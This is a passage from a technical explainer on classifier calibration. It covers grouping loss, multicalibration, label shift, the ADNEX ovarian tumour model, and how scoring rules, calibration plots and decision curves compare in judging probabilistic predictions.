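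The harm from grouping loss depends on the decision. Suppose, as before, that a false alarm has loss θ and a miss has loss 1 − θ, so we should act when the true probability is above θ. If θ is 0.5 and the prediction is 0.5, acting and not acting both have an average loss of 0.25. Knowing which cases have true probabilities of 0.2 and which have 0.8 would reduce the average loss to 0.10. If θ is 0.1, we would act on every case with or without that knowledge, so it would not reduce the loss.

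*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves general bounds on this avoidable loss. For a grouping loss of 0.09 at a calibrated prediction of 0.5, the avoidable loss is between 0.09 and 0.15 when θ is 0.5, and between 0 and 0.05 when θ is 0.1. The paper also reports tests of six language models on 14 hate-speech data sets. Isotonic regression improved decisions more than the more elaborate recalibration methods did. Fine-tuning gave larger gains, as did training a new model on the features and the old predictions, but one version of the new-model approach took ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression.

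### Subgroups and multicalibration

Often we don't need each individual's true probability, but we want the predictions to be right for certain groups. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, gives the example of a hospital's risk score. Even if 30% of all patients with a score of 0.3 have the adverse outcome, the score may be too high for older patients and too low for patients of a particular clinic.

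Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration in every group from a chosen collection:

P(Y = 1 | p = v, case in g) = v for every group g and prediction v.

If the collection contains only the whole population, the condition is ordinary calibration. If the collection contains every combination of features, the condition requires p = q(X) and leaves no grouping loss. We generally can't meet the condition by recalibrating each group separately, because groups overlap. An older patient at the clinic would get one corrected score as an older patient and another as a patient of the clinic.

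The usual measure of the error, as defined in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), is

largest value over all groups g of Σ |E[(v − Y) · 1(p = v and case in g)]|,

where the sum is over the predictions v. Suppose a spam filter gives every message a probability of 0.8, and the true frequency is 65% for known senders and 95% for unknown ones. If each group makes up half of the messages, the multicalibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. A group with the same error that makes up only 1% of the messages would contribute 0.0015. A small overall error therefore doesn't protect small groups unless we set the tolerance very low.

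Auditing small groups also requires labeling many messages. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the frequency in a group is 65% instead of 80%, a test at the 5% significance level needs roughly 60 labels from that group. If the group supplies 1% of the messages, we have to label about 6,000 to get them. The number of groups matters much less than their size. Testing 100 groups requires a stricter threshold for each, to limit false alarms, but this only raises the 60 labels per group to about 140.

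The same holds when there are too many groups to list, such as all the groups a small decision tree can define. Okoroafor measures the complexity of the collection of groups by its VC dimension d, which is below 20 for a list of a million groups. For a classifier with m distinct predictions, we can estimate the multicalibration error to within ε from about (d + m)/ε² labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

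Finding the worst group can be harder than collecting the labels. We don't know in advance whether the predictions for that group are too high or too low at each value v, so the method runs one search through the collection for each combination of directions. With m distinct predictions, that takes 2^m searches, or about a million when m is 20. Okoroafor proves that no fast method works for every collection of groups, even approximately, unless a standard assumption of complexity theory is false. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) had already shown that checking false positive rates across many subgroups is computationally hard. A stricter measure, swap multicalibration, lets the worst group differ from one prediction to the next. It needs only 2m searches, but about md/ε² labels.

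Learning a multicalibrated classifier takes more data than learning a calibrated one. For ordinary calibration, about 1/ε² labels are enough to reach a calibration error of ε, because we can predict the overall frequency for everyone. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that multicalibration takes about 1/ε³ labels when the number of groups grows even slowly as ε shrinks. Cutting the error tenfold then takes about 1,000 times as many labels, instead of 100. If the list of groups is fixed, the rate stays at 1/ε² because we can estimate one frequency for each combination of memberships. However, ten overlapping groups can have 1,024 combinations.

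### A change in class frequencies

Calibration is a property of a classifier in a particular population. Let π₀ be the frequency of class 1 in the population where we checked it, and let f₁(p) and f₀(p) be the shares of class 1 and class 0 cases that get prediction p. For a calibrated classifier, Bayes' rule gives

p/(1 − p) = [π₀/(1 − π₀)] × [f₁(p)/f₀(p)].

Suppose the frequency of class 1 changes to π, while the features keep the same distribution within each class. This is called label shift. The prediction depends only on the features, so f₁ and f₀ don't change, and the correct probability p* in the new population satisfies

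p*/(1 − p*) = [p/(1 − p)] × [π/(1 − π)]/[π₀/(1 − π₀)].

If class 1 falls from 50% of cases to 10%, we have to divide the predicted odds by 9. A prediction of 0.8 has odds of 4, which become 4/9, so the correct probability is 0.31. A prediction of 0.2 becomes 0.027. The ROC curve doesn't change, so a check of discrimination would not reveal the problem.

The class frequency can also change because the mix of features changes, while the true probability given the features stays the same. The table compares the two kinds of change for a classifier that predicts 0.2 and 0.8 equally often in the original population, where both predictions equal the true probabilities.

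| New population | Label shift | Change in the mix of features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases predicted 0.8 | 26% | 26% |
| Overall frequency of class 1 | 10% | 35.6% |
| True frequency after a prediction of 0.2 | 0.027 | 0.2 |
| True frequency after a prediction of 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.8 |

The predictions look the same in both columns, so we can't tell a label shift from a change in the mix of features without labels or outside knowledge. After a change in the mix of features, the original predictions are still correct, so applying the label-shift formula would wrongly turn 0.8 into 0.69 and 0.2 into 0.12.

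Grouping loss makes calibration more fragile under this second kind of change. Suppose a classifier predicts 0.5 for two types of case whose true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. If the second type grows from half of these cases to 90%, the observed frequency rises from 0.5 to 0.74, although each type's true probability stays the same. If the relation between features and labels itself changes, as when spammers change their wording, we cannot trust either the original predictions or the formula, and we need new labels.

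Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, consider label shift a reasonable assumption for many diagnoses, where a disease causes the symptoms and only its frequency differs between hospitals. It is less suitable for predicting a future event from a patient's present characteristics. They also point out that a single decision requires accurate probabilities only near its threshold. Suppose we act when the risk exceeds 10%, using a classifier developed with equally common classes. If class 1 makes up between 10% and 20% of future cases, the threshold corresponds to an unadjusted prediction between 0.31 and 0.5, and calibration matters only in that range. Flores and colleagues propose a score that averages the losses over such a range of class frequencies.

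Van Calster and colleagues illustrate a change of population with ADNEX, a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 women recruited between 1999 and 2012. Among 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, the model still separated malignant from benign tumours well, with an AUC of 0.91. However, there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted, and the odds of malignancy were on average about 2.2 times the predicted odds. The spread of the predictions was about right. Label shift would produce this pattern, but other changes could too.

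### Scoring rules or calibration plots

Ferrer and Ramos argue that calibration measures should play no part in judging a classifier's probabilities, because a calibrated classifier can be useless and some miscalibrated ones are useful. They recommend the average of a proper scoring rule, which measures the loss from decisions based on those probabilities. It also gives us a single number for choosing between two classifiers when one has the lower ECE and the other the lower error rate. The 0.1/0.9 classifier, for instance, has a worse ECE than a constant prediction of 0.5 but a better Brier score.

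Ferrer and Ramos still want developers to measure calibration to decide whether to add a calibration map. If nobody can change the classifier, they see no practical reason to report its calibration. Their calibration loss is the average score before adding the map minus the average score after adding it. The CORP miscalibration term is a similar difference, but CORP fits the map to the test labels, while Ferrer and Ramos prefer to fit it on separate data. For the 0.1/0.9 classifier, a perfect map would lower the log loss from 0.545 to 0.500, a relative calibration loss of 8%.

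Van Calster and colleagues disagree and list a calibration plot among the essential results for any medical prediction model. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps that recommendation. Doctors and patients act on the stated probability, and an average score doesn't show whether that probability is too high or too low. For ADNEX, doctors often choose more extensive surgery when the predicted risk is at least 10%. If the predicted odds are always 2.2 times too low, a woman with a stated risk of 8% has a true risk of about 16%, so she would get the less extensive operation when she should have the more extensive one.

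Calibration information is useful even if nobody can change the model. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that when the calibration curve never decreases, moving the decision threshold removes all the loss that miscalibration causes. For ADNEX, a true risk of 10% corresponds to a predicted risk of about 5%, so a hospital could lower its threshold from 10% to about 5%. Van Calster and colleagues found that the expected cost in their data was lowest at a threshold of 6%.

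Two classifiers with the same average score can also suit different users. A calibrated classifier that predicts 0.217 and 0.783 equally often has a Brier score of 0.17, the same as the 0.1/0.9 classifier's. The table gives their average losses at two decision thresholds.

| Threshold θ | Overconfident, 0.1 and 0.9 | Calibrated, 0.217 and 0.783 | Constant, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.109 | 0.250 |
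| 0.85 | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the overconfident classifier is slightly better because it discriminates better. At 0.85, it leads us to act on cases with a stated probability of 0.9 but a true frequency of only 0.8, so we would do better never to act. For a single decision with a known threshold, we should use the decision loss itself as the scoring rule, as Ferrer and Ramos could reply. But people who publish a classifier often don't know what decisions others will make with it, and a calibration plot lets each user check the range that matters to them. A proper score is better for choosing between classifiers, and a calibration plot should accompany the one we choose.

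### Comparing classifiers by their decisions

*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) compares two classifiers across all possible decisions. Its informativeness gap is the most by which one classifier's average payoff can exceed the other's in any decision problem where each action's payoff differs by at most 1 between the two outcomes. This gap equals twice the largest difference between the classifiers' average losses at any threshold θ.

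The gap between two classifiers is the first one's largest advantage over the second, so we calculate it in both directions. The overconfident classifier's largest advantage over the calibrated one with the same Brier score is 0.017, while the calibrated one's largest advantage is 0.10. Someone who doesn't know the users' thresholds would therefore take less risk with the calibrated classifier. A gap of zero in one direction means that the first classifier is never better than the second for any decision.

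A perfectly calibrated forecast can be less useful than a slightly miscalibrated one. Feng, Qian and Tang compare a calibrated forecast that always gives a 50% chance of rain with one that gives 0% or 100% on 99% of days and is always right on those days. On the remaining days, the second forecast gives 49% when the true frequency is 51%, or 51% when it is 49%. It is still at least as good as the first for every decision.

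They also state that a forecast of 1% on every dry day and 99% on every rainy day does worse than the constant forecast in some decisions, but their own formula contradicts this. People using the 1%/99% forecast always decide correctly if their threshold is between those two values, and otherwise make the same decision as they would with the constant forecast. The 0.1/0.9 classifier is a valid example of their point, since the constant prediction beats it at a threshold of 0.85.

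The gap depends on the single most favourable decision problem, which may be one nobody faces. Decision curves avoid this by showing only plausible thresholds. At each threshold θ, they plot the net benefit, which is the share of cases that are true positives minus θ/(1 − θ) times the share that are false positives. For ADNEX at a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is 0.443, compared with 0.428 for giving every woman the more extensive surgery. The difference is equivalent to about 1.4 more correctly treated malignant tumours per 100 women, with no additional unnecessary surgery. Van Calster and colleagues found that the model did better than treating everyone or treating no one at every threshold from 5% to 40%, although it underestimated the risk across almost its whole range.
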